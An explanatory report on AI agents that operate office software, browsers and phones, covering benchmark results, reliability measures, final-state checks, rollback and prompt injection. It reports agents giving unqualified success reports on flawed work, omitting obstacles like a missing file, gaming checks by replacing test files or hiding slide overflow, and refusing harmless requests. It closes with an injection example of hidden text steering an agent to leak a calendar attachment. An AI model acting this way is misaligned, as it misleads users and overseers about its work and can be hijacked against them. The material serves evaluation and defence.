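Artificial Analysis prevented agents from bypassing the interface in this way in its December 2026 study. Its 52 tasks use the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each task, the agent receives a short brief and files in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and has to edit the files in the browser.

The agent gets 17 tools. Fifteen control the browser, one sends several actions together and one ends the task. The agent receives screenshots, but not the documents' text or an accessibility tree, and it has no direct access to the files. Microsoft draws much of the Office interface on a canvas, so the page's source would not contain a readable spreadsheet anyway. Every task has a two-hour limit. Most allow 120 rounds, plus 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file.

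A fixed program then grades the saved files item by item, without using a language model, and gives partial credit. For the supplies spreadsheet, it checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis had intended to publish a benchmark, but these scores were too high to distinguish the best models. It tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models by how well they used the browser.

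Most of the points the top four lost came from two unusual tasks that involve tracing a drawn line by eye. On the other 50 tasks, Opus lost no points and the other three models each scored at least 99.5%, so their ranking depends mostly on how well they traced the lines.

Mouse and keyboard control was no longer an obstacle for the leading models. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis examined the points that seven models lost and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. A likely reason is that a misplaced click usually shows in the next screenshot, while a misread figure looks normal once the agent has typed it into a cell.

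The agents rarely mentioned these mistakes in their reports. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 attempts that the agents finished but that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limit. The 400 exclude every perfect attempt, so 87% is not the share of all reports that were wrong. Still, a user could seldom tell from the report which files needed correcting. Some errors also recurred on every repeat run.

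### The same tasks with code

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser. The models received the same briefs and files, with one tool to run code, one to view an image and one to finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way and cost much less:

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

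Astra and Sol also cost about half as much with code. The gap was wider on a further set of 25 long banking tasks, which had a median of ten source files per task. Using code on these tasks cost about 80% less for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. An agent using code can read the exact values in a file, while a browser agent has to scroll through the file and pay for many screenshots.

The model affects price and speed more than the route does. Terra and Opus both scored 98% in the browser, but an Opus attempt cost 17 times as much. Artificial Analysis estimates that generating the text for one task takes Terra 1.9 minutes, Opus 7.8 minutes and the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Pro about an hour, not counting the time the browser takes to respond.

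The study's title calls browser-based office work "solved", which is broader than its evidence. All three applications come from one company and have similar menus, and the models' training data probably included many descriptions of them. Specialist software can be much harder. When Liu, Ding and colleagues ran tests on scientific applications, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 42.6% of the tasks and people completed 59.8%, although the model could use code in most of the programs. Further training on about 10,900 recorded runs raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 5.9% to 64.1%, so much of the difficulty came from not knowing the software.

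The office tasks also begin with a clear brief and the right files. Real office work often includes finding those files, noticing that a colleague has changed the request, or asking what an unclear instruction means. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include this kind of work.

Finally, 52 tasks are too few to reveal rare faults. If clicking errors spoiled 5.6% of similar office tasks, a random sample of 52 would still contain no such error about one time in twenty. A company that has an agent edit thousands of spreadsheets would need a much larger test to learn how often the agent damages one.

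## Which interface works best on the same tasks

In the Artificial Analysis study, agents did office tasks more cheaply with code than through the browser. In other comparisons, agents did better using the screen, and in some there was almost no difference. Most of the disagreement comes from which commands the agents had, how strong their models were and how the researchers chose the tasks.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

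A fair comparison of interfaces gives both agents the same task, starting state, model and checker, and changes only the interface. Otherwise, something else may explain the difference in results. Suppose one agent moves the budget review by clicking, another does it through the calendar's API, and the clicking agent succeeds more often. That agent may have had a stronger model or started with the right week already open. Its checker may also have accepted a screenshot that looked right, while the other agent's checker read the stored event.

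The wording of a task can also favour one interface. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took desktop tasks whose instructions listed on-screen steps and rewrote the instructions to describe only the result, such as three audio tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface.

Each agent then has to keep to its own interface. Zhou and colleagues told their screen agents not to type commands in a terminal window, and told their command-line agents to change files only through the commands supplied for each application. These rules isolate the effect of the interface, but they also exclude shortcuts that an agent would take in real work.

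### Screen against command line and API

Four studies compare using software through the screen with using it through a text-based route. Zhou and colleagues used 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, and *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 343 tasks in 14. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Android phones, which accept typed commands through a developers' tool called the Android Debug Bridge. Aggarwal and Welleck (November 2026) used purpose-built software to test agents on finding their way through 3D scenes and selecting objects in scans and videos. They report scores from 0 to 100 on several measures, while the other three studies report the share of tasks completed.

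| Study | Tasks | Screen | Command line or API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 440 desktop tasks, best model on each route | GPT-5.4: 59.1% | GPT-5.5: 48.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same tasks, one model | GPT-5.4: 59.1% | GPT-5.4: 24.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | 343 desktop tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 73.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 67.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | AndroidWorld, 116 phone tasks | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B: 69.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 71.8% |
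| Gu and colleagues | MobileWorld, 117 phone tasks | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B: 43.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.9% |
| Gu and colleagues | 45 kinds of task that suit the command line | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B: 33.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 68.9% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Following directions in a 3D scene | Gemini Flash: 85.2 | Gemini Flash: 83.9 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Navigating by talking to a guide | Gemini Flash: 63.4 | Gemini Flash: 67.4 |
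| Aggarwal and Welleck | Selecting parts of a 3D scan | Gemini Flash: 28.1 | Gemini Flash: 26.7 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Selecting objects in a video | Gemini Flash: 94.6 | Gemini Flash: 95.8 |

In both desktop studies, the screen agents completed more tasks but took much longer. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds per task on the screen and 141 seconds on the command line. GPT-5.4 was faster than Sonnet 4.6 on the screen, at 288 seconds, and completed 75.2% of the tasks. In the 440-task study, the best screen agent averaged 456 seconds and the best command-line agent 188.

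Results varied widely between applications, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 using the screen did far better than GPT-5.5 using the command line at web tasks (88.2% against 35.3%) and presentations (78.1% against 46.9%). GPT-5.5 using the command line did better at computer-aided design (67.3% against 46.9%) and text documents (64.1% against 51.3%).

### Missing commands

Zhou and colleagues' command-line agents depended on CLI-Anything, an open-source toolkit that packages desktop applications as command-line programs for agents. If the toolkit had no working command for an operation, the agent had no permitted way to perform it. For example, one task was to add a label track with four chapter titles to an audiobook in Audacity. The screen agents succeeded by using Audacity's menus, but the command-line agents failed because the available commands did not reliably create the labels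 in the saved project.

The reverse happened with a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io. The commands could create pages, shapes and connecting lines directly. The screen agents had to draw everything by hand, and they reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing.

The researchers measured the gaps by comparing the commands with everything the checkers looked for, and found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. Missing or faulty commands were the main cause of failure in 93.8% of a sample of 80 failed command-line runs. After GPT-5.5 repaired the commands in a separate step, its success rate on the tasks rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than the best screen result.

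However, GPT-5.5 could see the checkers' requirements when it made the repairs. A developer writing commands for real users would not know in advance exactly what each task needs, so 69.3% is an upper estimate of what better commands could achieve. With the repairs, the success rate stayed at 35.3% for web tasks and fell from 47.2% to 41.7% for spreadsheet tasks.

In Wei and colleagues' study, agents could work around missing commands by writing Bash and Python scripts. With Sonnet 4.6, the screen-based agent scored only 6 points higher than the command-line agent, compared with 24 points higher under Zhou and colleagues' stricter rules. Wei and colleagues had also removed applications unsuited to a terminal, which would have helped the command-line agent.

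Aggarwal and Welleck avoided the problem by giving both interfaces the same operations. Scores with the screen and the API were within four points of each other on every kind of task, and each interface scored higher in two of the four comparisons. This is good evidence that a capable model loses little by working through a screen when the operations match. But the agents didn't have to navigate the crowded menus of ordinary office software, so the result may not apply to it.

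Screen agents also struggle with such menus. Of 80 failed screen runs in the 440-task study, 61.3% failed mainly because the agent carried out the steps wrongly or stopped too early, and 38.7% because it could not find the right control. To test whether written directions would help, Zhou and colleagues added menu paths and the order of steps to 176 tasks. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

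### Tasks that suit one interface

The command line has its largest lead in the phone study, whose tasks Gu and colleagues chose to cover requests that touchscreens handle poorly, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or listing the three largest categories of expenses. Other tasks combined information from several apps, such as finding out who had sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. Each of the 45 task templates had three versions with different details.

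All three command-line agents beat all three screen agents on this set. On tasks that involved several apps, no screen agent completed more than 11.1%, while the command-line agents completed 26% to 48%. A database query can compare messages with meetings in one step, but a screen agent has to remember what it read in one app while it looks through another.

The other two phone benchmarks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, were not selected in this way. Other researchers had built them for screen agents, and the command line led by 2.5 points on AndroidWorld and 8.7 points on MobileWorld. Gu and colleagues also used a language model to help work out which tasks typed commands could solve. They found solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the rest involved visual content or recording, such as copying figures from a photographed receipt or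 taking a picture.

The phone results also mix the effects of the interface and the model. The screen agents ran on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them specially trained for phones, while the best command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7. With the weaker model MiniMax M2.7, a command-line agent completed 16.8% of MobileWorld, compared with GUI-Owl's 43.2%. The study shows that a general coding agent can operate a phone well without its screen, but not how much of the lead came from the command line.

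### Model strength and training

A stronger model can complete more tasks with the same commands. On the 440 desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had identical command-line tools, but GPT-5.5 completed twice as many. Weaker models benefit more from a better interface. Gu and colleagues added four simple tools for database queries and file operations, which also handled the quotation marks that models often get wrong in shell commands. On AndroidWorld, the tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another. No other model's score changed by more than 1.4 points.

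An agent can also have both a screen and a shell, but it has to switch between them at the right times. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on 244 OSWorld tasks with and without command-line tools. The tools raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 66.8% to 68.0% and Kimi K2.5's from 53.7% to 54.5%. The study then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,923 successful runs in which both interfaces were available. The trained model completed 23.4% of the tasks with the screen alone and 40.2% with both.

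Adding a second interface can also lower a model's score. In *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 38.8% on OSWorld using the screen alone, but 18.4% when it was also given a shell. The same untrained model had gained about three points from a second interface in the tests by Shi, Wang and colleagues. Their harness supplied a list of commands for each application and the path of the file to edit. Chen and colleagues provided a general shell and required the model to write even mouse clicks as code inside shell commands. This unfamiliar format could explain much of the drop.

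Chen and colleagues reversed the loss by rewarding the model during training for its choice of interface as well as its result. For each training task, they ran 16 attempts with the screen, 16 with the shell and 16 with both to find out whether the shell gave a clear advantage. The model earned extra reward if it succeeded and used the shell only on tasks where the shell helped, and it lost reward for each command that failed to run. After training, it completed 53.6% of OSWorld tasks in an average of 14 steps. A version trained similarly for the screen alone completed 50.4% in 22 steps.

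### MCP against the command line

MCP and the command line are both text-based, so it is possible to offer exactly the same operations through each. A shop's search, for instance, could be an MCP call with a `query` argument or a typed command such as `search --query "desk lamp"`. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, built such pairs for three simulated environments and ran the same code behind both. ALFWorld contains household tasks, WebShop contains shopping tasks and ScienceWorld contains simple experiments. The table gives each model's score with the command line, followed by its score with MCP:

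| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

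Models did better with the command line in 10 of the 18 comparisons and with MCP in the other 8. No model did better with the same interface in all three environments. Token use also varied by environment. Compared with the command line, Qwen3-14B used about 55,000 more tokens per task with MCP in ALFWorld, but 35,000 fewer in WebShop.

The form of a command affects which actions the agent chooses as well as whether the model writes the command correctly. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, the two versions of the agent behaved differently at some point, usually near the beginning and most often because they chose different actions. Each choice changed what the agent read next, so a small early difference could lead to a different result.

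Some failures still occurred only because the model wrote the call for a valid action incorrectly. Shi, Pang and Li therefore had the model choose the action before writing the call. If the call failed, the model could fix the call but not change the action. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface.

The study tested mostly small or older models. The differences for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which had the highest average score, were all below four points. The agents were also limited to a fixed list of commands, so they lacked one of the main advantages of a real shell, the ability to combine commands in a script.

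### Old and new releases of the same software

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents old and new releases of the same programs to study which features make an interface easy for an agent to use. Comparing whole interfaces does not show this. Developers had changed the programs' interfaces over the years for human users, so the researchers did not have to invent the differences.

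The study used 255 tasks in six applications: the mapping program QGIS, the 3D programs Blender and FreeCAD, the drawing program Inkscape, and LibreOffice's Writer and Impress. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted the tasks on four releases of each application, with the same harness and checkers. The agents worked through the programs' scripting interfaces and never used the screen. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed, so the success rates are higher than a user would get from a single attempt.

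In every application, both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest. The largest gain was in QGIS, where Haiku's success rate rose from 33% in version 3.10 to 65% in version 3.44, and DeepSeek's rose from 41% to 69%. The researchers had confirmed that every release could produce the required file, so the older versions were capable of the tasks but harder to use.

One task asked for a map that coloured countries by gross domestic product in intervals of equal width. If each interval covered $2 trillion, for example, the first class would run from 0 to 2 trillion, the next from 2 to 4 trillion, and so on. In version 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven such classes and assemble the map's colour scheme through a long series of poorly described calls. Version 3.44 had a clearly described operation that created all the classes from the interval width:

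| | QGIS 3.10 | QGIS 3.44 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had to specify | Eleven separate classes | One interval width |
| Turns | 33 | 11 |
| Input tokens | 662,000 | 36,000 |
| Result | Failure | Success |

### Three properties of a good interface for agents

Wu and colleagues explain their results with three properties. One of them, discoverability, means that an agent can find out while it works which operations exist and how to use them. In FreeCAD 0.21, users had to store a model's reusable measurements in named spreadsheet cells. FreeCAD 1.0 added an object specifically for these measurements, which an agent can find by inspecting the model. In QGIS, the average function description grew by 20% between the oldest and newest releases.

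A manual is a poor substitute for such descriptions. With offline copies of the official documentation, Kimi K2.5 improved by 1.4 points and the other three models tested did slightly worse. The agents used more tokens on reading, and some of the material was irrelevant or described a different version of the software.

Granularity is the size of the operations, which should match what users commonly want so that the agent doesn't have to build each result from many small calls. The equal-interval operation in QGIS is one example. Another is exporting a multi-page document from Inkscape, which took 101 turns in an old release and 30 in a newer one that could treat the pages as one document.

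On QGIS tasks solved in every release, Haiku needed 30% fewer operations in the newest version but spent as many turns exploring. DeepSeek explored 31% less but used slightly more operations. The link between these properties and success is therefore plausible, but the releases also differed in many other ways.

Observability means the agent can read back what it has changed. QGIS has a command that sets the angle of a fill pattern but none that reads it, so an agent has to search through the pattern's layers to find the value. Observability had improved little across the releases, probably because a person can look at the map.

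The calendar illustrates all three. Its developers could offer a clearly described operation for moving a meeting, so the agent doesn't have to delete the meeting and recreate it with the same guests. They should also let the agent read the new time and guest list afterwards. SWE-agent's edit command similarly displayed the changed lines after every edit.

### An interface built from the running program

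Wu and colleagues used these properties to design ANIS, a system that generates a command-line interface for an installed application. A coding agent looks for operations in the running program and tries them. It then saves and reopens the file, and keeps only the operations whose effects are still there. ANIS groups the resulting commands by the object they affect, such as a map layer, and adds a command to read each setting where the program allows it.

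ANIS also looks for sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests and serve the same purpose. It turns each into a single command. In QGIS, for example, five commands that create a printed page and add the map, legend, scale bar and title became one. The researchers tested the system on 368 tasks, with two more applications, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc and the image editor GIMP:

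| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own scripting interface | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with combined commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

Success rose modestly, but token use fell by about three-quarters. As in the 440-task study, CLI-Anything did badly because of missing commands, which accounted for 98.7% of its failed tasks. ANIS also had gaps. With DeepSeek, it scored 77.4% in FreeCAD, compared with 96.8% for FreeCAD's own scripting interface, partly because many FreeCAD operations work only after the user has prepared other objects.

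The researchers tested observability directly by blocking DeepSeek from using the commands that read a file's state. Its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% overall, and by 30 percentage points in the spreadsheet program. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair towards a table. With the reading commands, it looked up the chair's direction and turned it correctly. Without them, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had worked, but the chair faced the wrong way.

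Generating the commands took 17 to 36 hours per application, which makes sense only for software that agents will use often. The researchers also built the combined commands from runs on the same tasks they later used for testing. In a separate test on 110 new tasks, such commands raised the number solved from 64 to 67, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Choosing a route

A structured call makes sense when an API or MCP server covers the whole task, including a way to read the result. Moving one meeting is a typical case. If the same operations are available through MCP and as typed commands, neither is better in general, so a developer should test both with the model that will use them.

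A shell in which the agent can write scripts suits tasks that involve many items, such as renaming a thousand files or finding every expense above a limit. It also lets a strong model write a script when no available command does what it needs. A weaker model may do better with a short list of well-described tools than with an open shell.

An agent should use the screen when the result is visual, such as a chart whose labels must not overlap, or when a necessary command is missing, even if it discovers this halfway through a task. The strongest current models lose few points to clicking errors, so speed and cost are now often better reasons to avoid the screen than doubts about the agent's ability to use it.

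## Errors, repeat runs and false reports of success

When an agent's mistake produces an error message, the agent has a chance to correct it. Other mistakes look like success, both in the record of the run and in the agent's report to the user.

### Where errors arise

Errors can arise at every stage of the agent loop, starting with the choice of tool. In the Astropy case from Xiang, Xu and colleagues, for example, the debugger was a poor fit for the problem because it needed a separate command for every small step.

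An agent can also choose the right tool and give it a wrong argument. In the Blender task from *A Decade in a Day*, the command that turned the chair the wrong way still returned a success message, because 180 degrees is a valid angle.

The agent may then misread what the software returns. In the office study by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on the two line-tracing tasks.

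On long tasks, agents lose track of the current state. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* missed messages that arrived during a task. An agent filing an expense claim could miss a colleague's correction and submit the old amount.

Finally, an agent can stop too early. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as buying something or applying for a job. GPT-5.4 averaged 13 tool calls per task, while the six models that scored higher averaged roughly 42 to 86. In many of their failed runs, six of the eight models reached the last confirmation step but never submitted the order or form.

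Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often different failures occur in business work. Their agents used MCP-compatible tools to change bookings, refund orders, update insurance claims and handle requests from employees. A simulated user revealed some of the necessary facts only if the agent asked. Each failed run received one label, according to its most prominent sign of failure:

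| Main sign of failure | Average of 14 models | GPT-6 Astra | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery from a tool error, unmet condition or failed lookup | 79.9% | 97.0% | 67.4% |
| A completed change that was wrong | 10.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |
| An incomplete or contradictory answer to the user | 7.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| No attempt at a necessary change | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

These labels describe visible signs rather than causes, so the top row can include wrong tools, wrong arguments and misread messages. Wrong changes were the main sign of failure in about 0.8% of all GPT-6 Astra runs, compared with 22% for the much older o3-pro. Most of Astra's failures included a warning that a harness could detect, such as an error message or an empty search result.

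### The arithmetic of long tasks

If every step of a task succeeds with the same probability, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is that probability multiplied by itself once per step. For 100 steps:

```
99%   reliable steps:  0.99^100  ≈ 0.37
99.9% reliable steps:  0.999^100 ≈ 0.90
```

An agent that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. This calculation leaves out repair, although people often use it to argue that agents can't do long tasks. An agent that clicks the wrong cell can notice this in the next screenshot and click again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a mistake uncorrected, and the success rate rises to 90%.

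Mistakes also cluster. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 100 of the 10,000 steps wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37 tasks have no mistakes. If they all come from one task that the agent misunderstood from the start, 99 tasks have none. Real runs fall between these two cases. In the SWE-agent study, for example, one failed edit made further failures much more likely.

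The number of steps an agent takes isn't fixed in advance. In *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones, partly because it kept retrying actions that could not work. The failed runs' extra length was therefore partly a result of failure rather than a cause of it.

### Two ways to score repeated runs

A single run doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and use two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Lambert credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that talk to users while operating tools. For a task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p:

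```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random in 10% of runs on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always fails one task in ten and never fails the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |

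The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. A company could safely give the second agent the nine kinds of task it always completes, once it knew which they were. The first agent might fail any task on any day, but running the task again would usually help.

Evaluators have to estimate these values from a limited number of runs. If three out of four runs succeed, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

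pass@k is the more useful measure when somebody can cheaply pick out the good result, as a programmer can with a thorough set of tests. For an agent that processes refunds unattended, pass^k matters more, because every customer gets only one run.

### How often agents repeat a success

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all runs. It completed 47.5% of the tasks every time and averaged about 36% on the rest. The risk of failure therefore differed between tasks. If it had been the same for all of them, the model would have completed almost none 20 times in a row.

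Other models were less consistent. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but succeeded every time on only 17.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks and every time on 10.9%, so a demonstration that showed only its best attempts would greatly overstate its reliability. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose replies could differ between runs.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 on all five attempts.

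Stronger models can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of software failures, with three runs per case. Replacing the Luna model with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it reduced the share solved in some but not all runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites research in which gains in capability did not bring comparable gains in reliability.

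Running an agent again won't correct an error it makes every time. For four of the models in the office study, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt. A user who gets the same wrong figure from two runs may take the agreement as confirmation.

### A study of 45 browser agents

None of 45 agents scored the full 20 points in a study by Decodo, a company that sells services for collecting web data, according to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a fuller account and explains what the points mean.

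Decodo gave each product up to two points for how clearly its vendor documented each of ten functions, including filling in forms, making purchases, working across tabs and asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. It then tested selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act scored highest, with 18 points each. Purchases and other transactions had the lowest average of the ten functions, 0.43 out of two.

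The scores are therefore better evidence of which functions products offer than of how often those functions work. A score of 18 out of 20 does not mean that an agent completes nine tasks in ten, because a product could lose points for lacking a scheduling function or because its vendor documented a function poorly. TechRadar writes that agents can often reach the checkout but can't complete the purchase, yet six products received full marks for transactions. Those six account for 12 of the roughly 19 points that all 45 products earned in that category, so most of the others must have scored zero.

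### Why scores fall on live websites

*ClawBench* measures agents' success on tasks across 144 live websites, where they fill in real forms. The researchers' software blocks the final request before it reaches the site, so no order or application goes through. A language model then compares each run with a person's run on the same task. For Sonnet 4.6's runs, the judging model's verdicts matched a human reviewer's 93% of the time.

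Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 33.3%, far below its reported results on established tests such as OSWorld. On 68 of the 153 tasks, all eight models failed. The models all date from early 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do, but the reasons for the failures are still useful.

Many runs failed because a website's defences against automated visitors blocked the agent. Controlled tests usually leave out such defences. Agents also refused some harmless requests that had real consequences, or hesitated before clicking the final button. *The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025) distinguishes reading information on a website from changing it. Logins and slow or unreliable connections matter more when changing information. An agent can look up train times without an account, but it usually needs one to change a booking.

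Unlike the office study, *ClawBench* also gives no credit for a nearly complete form. Agents in the office study had the further advantage of starting with a clear brief and the right files. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) removed that advantage by setting 100 everyday tasks in workspaces with messy files and conflicting sources. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%. Disorganised information can thus lower success even without a live website.

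Stopping before a purchase can also be the right behaviour. *ClawBench* counts stopping as a failure because the user asked for the whole task, whereas Decodo awards points for a confirmation step. A fair test of an agent that asks for confirmation before buying would include a user who replies.

### Reports that leave out failures

An agent's report can be wrong because the agent is unaware of its error. If it misreads 130 as 180, nothing in its context contradicts the total it enters. This could explain many of the 349 flawed attempts at office tasks in which the agent said without caveats that it had finished the work. Li and colleagues also found agents that updated the wrong record and reported success.

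In other cases, the agent doesn't mention an obstacle it met. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two of its alignment tests. One such obstacle was a missing file. If an agent can't open the June accounts and uses the May figures instead, the summary may look normal, and the user would learn of the substitution only if the agent mentioned it. On most of the other tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

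OpenAI says added instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Users who run the models in another harness may not benefit unless its developers add similar ones. But instructions can't make an agent report an error it hasn't noticed, so somebody or something else has to check the work.

### Checking the final state

A check on the final state ignores the agent's report and inspects the software. For the budget review, it could read the calendar and test three conditions:

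- The review starts on Thursday at 14:00.
- Its length and guest list are the same as before.
- No other event has changed.

Li and colleagues pass a task only if all three conditions hold. But in ordinary use, nobody has written such conditions in advance.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that lets the user state what a task requires. It shows the values the agent should set, the facts it must preserve and the values currently on the screen. In the paper's example, a user postpones a project briefing by a day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement must change but a flight booking must stay the same. A separate verifier, which has no access to the agent's reasoning, takes fresh screenshots and compares them with these requirements. In an automated test of 36 tasks, this approach improved compliance with the requirements but cost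 more to run.

The verifier can check only what the user has specified and what appears on the screen. It may also misread a figure that the agent misread, particularly if both use the same model. Reading the exact value from an API or a saved file, where available, avoids this risk.

Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. Lambert describes training runs in which agents replaced test files with ones that did nothing. In another case, a model hid the overflowing part of a slide so that the slide would measure the right size. Checks are therefore more reliable when the agent can't edit them and when they test the result the user needs instead of something easier to measure.

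### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the user or harness can return. A commit can serve as a checkpoint for code, letting a programmer discard an agent's faulty edits and start again from the last good version. A virtual machine allows the state of a whole computer to be saved. According to Lambert, the system used to train Kimi K3 does this in 133 milliseconds, so a harness could save the state before every risky step with little delay.

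Neither kind of checkpoint covers effects outside the saved system. Restoring the agent's computer does not move a meeting back in an online calendar or recall the emails to its guests. Yang, Pu and colleagues therefore label actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can reverse a change to a draft, and it can compensate for a mistaken booking by cancelling it, though the user may have to pay a fee. Sending a guest a confidential message is irreversible once the guest has read it.

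Rollback can also destroy good work. If a colleague has edited a shared document since the checkpoint, restoring the old version removes those edits too. TaskVM shows such outside changes as conflicts for the user to resolve.

Even a perfect rollback helps only after somebody notices the error, and a misread figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for weeks. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked beforehand. For example, a shopping agent can show the user the item, price and delivery address before it places the order. In Decodo's study, only Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop had documentation showing that they could both complete a purchase and pause for confirmation before the final step.

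## Malicious instructions in pages, files and tool descriptions

An attacker can make an agent misbehave by placing text where the agent will read it. This is called prompt injection, which Willison (2026) defines as an attack on applications built on language models. It succeeds when the agent treats the planted text as an instruction from its user.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

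The model receives standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and tool results as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate these parts, and training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the markers only influence the model's predictions, and the same network processes every token. Tool results also have to affect what the model does next, or the agent could not use them.

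Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type part of a command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. According to the website Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

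Suppose a user asks an agent to find a caterer's phone number and add it to the calendar entry for Thursday's budget review, which has the draft budget attached.

1. The agent opens the caterer's page. An attacker has added a sentence there in white letters on a white background. It is addressed to AI assistants and claims that every booking needs a certain outside email address on the guest list.
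2. The harness converts the page to text. The colours disappear, so the sentence looks like any other line.
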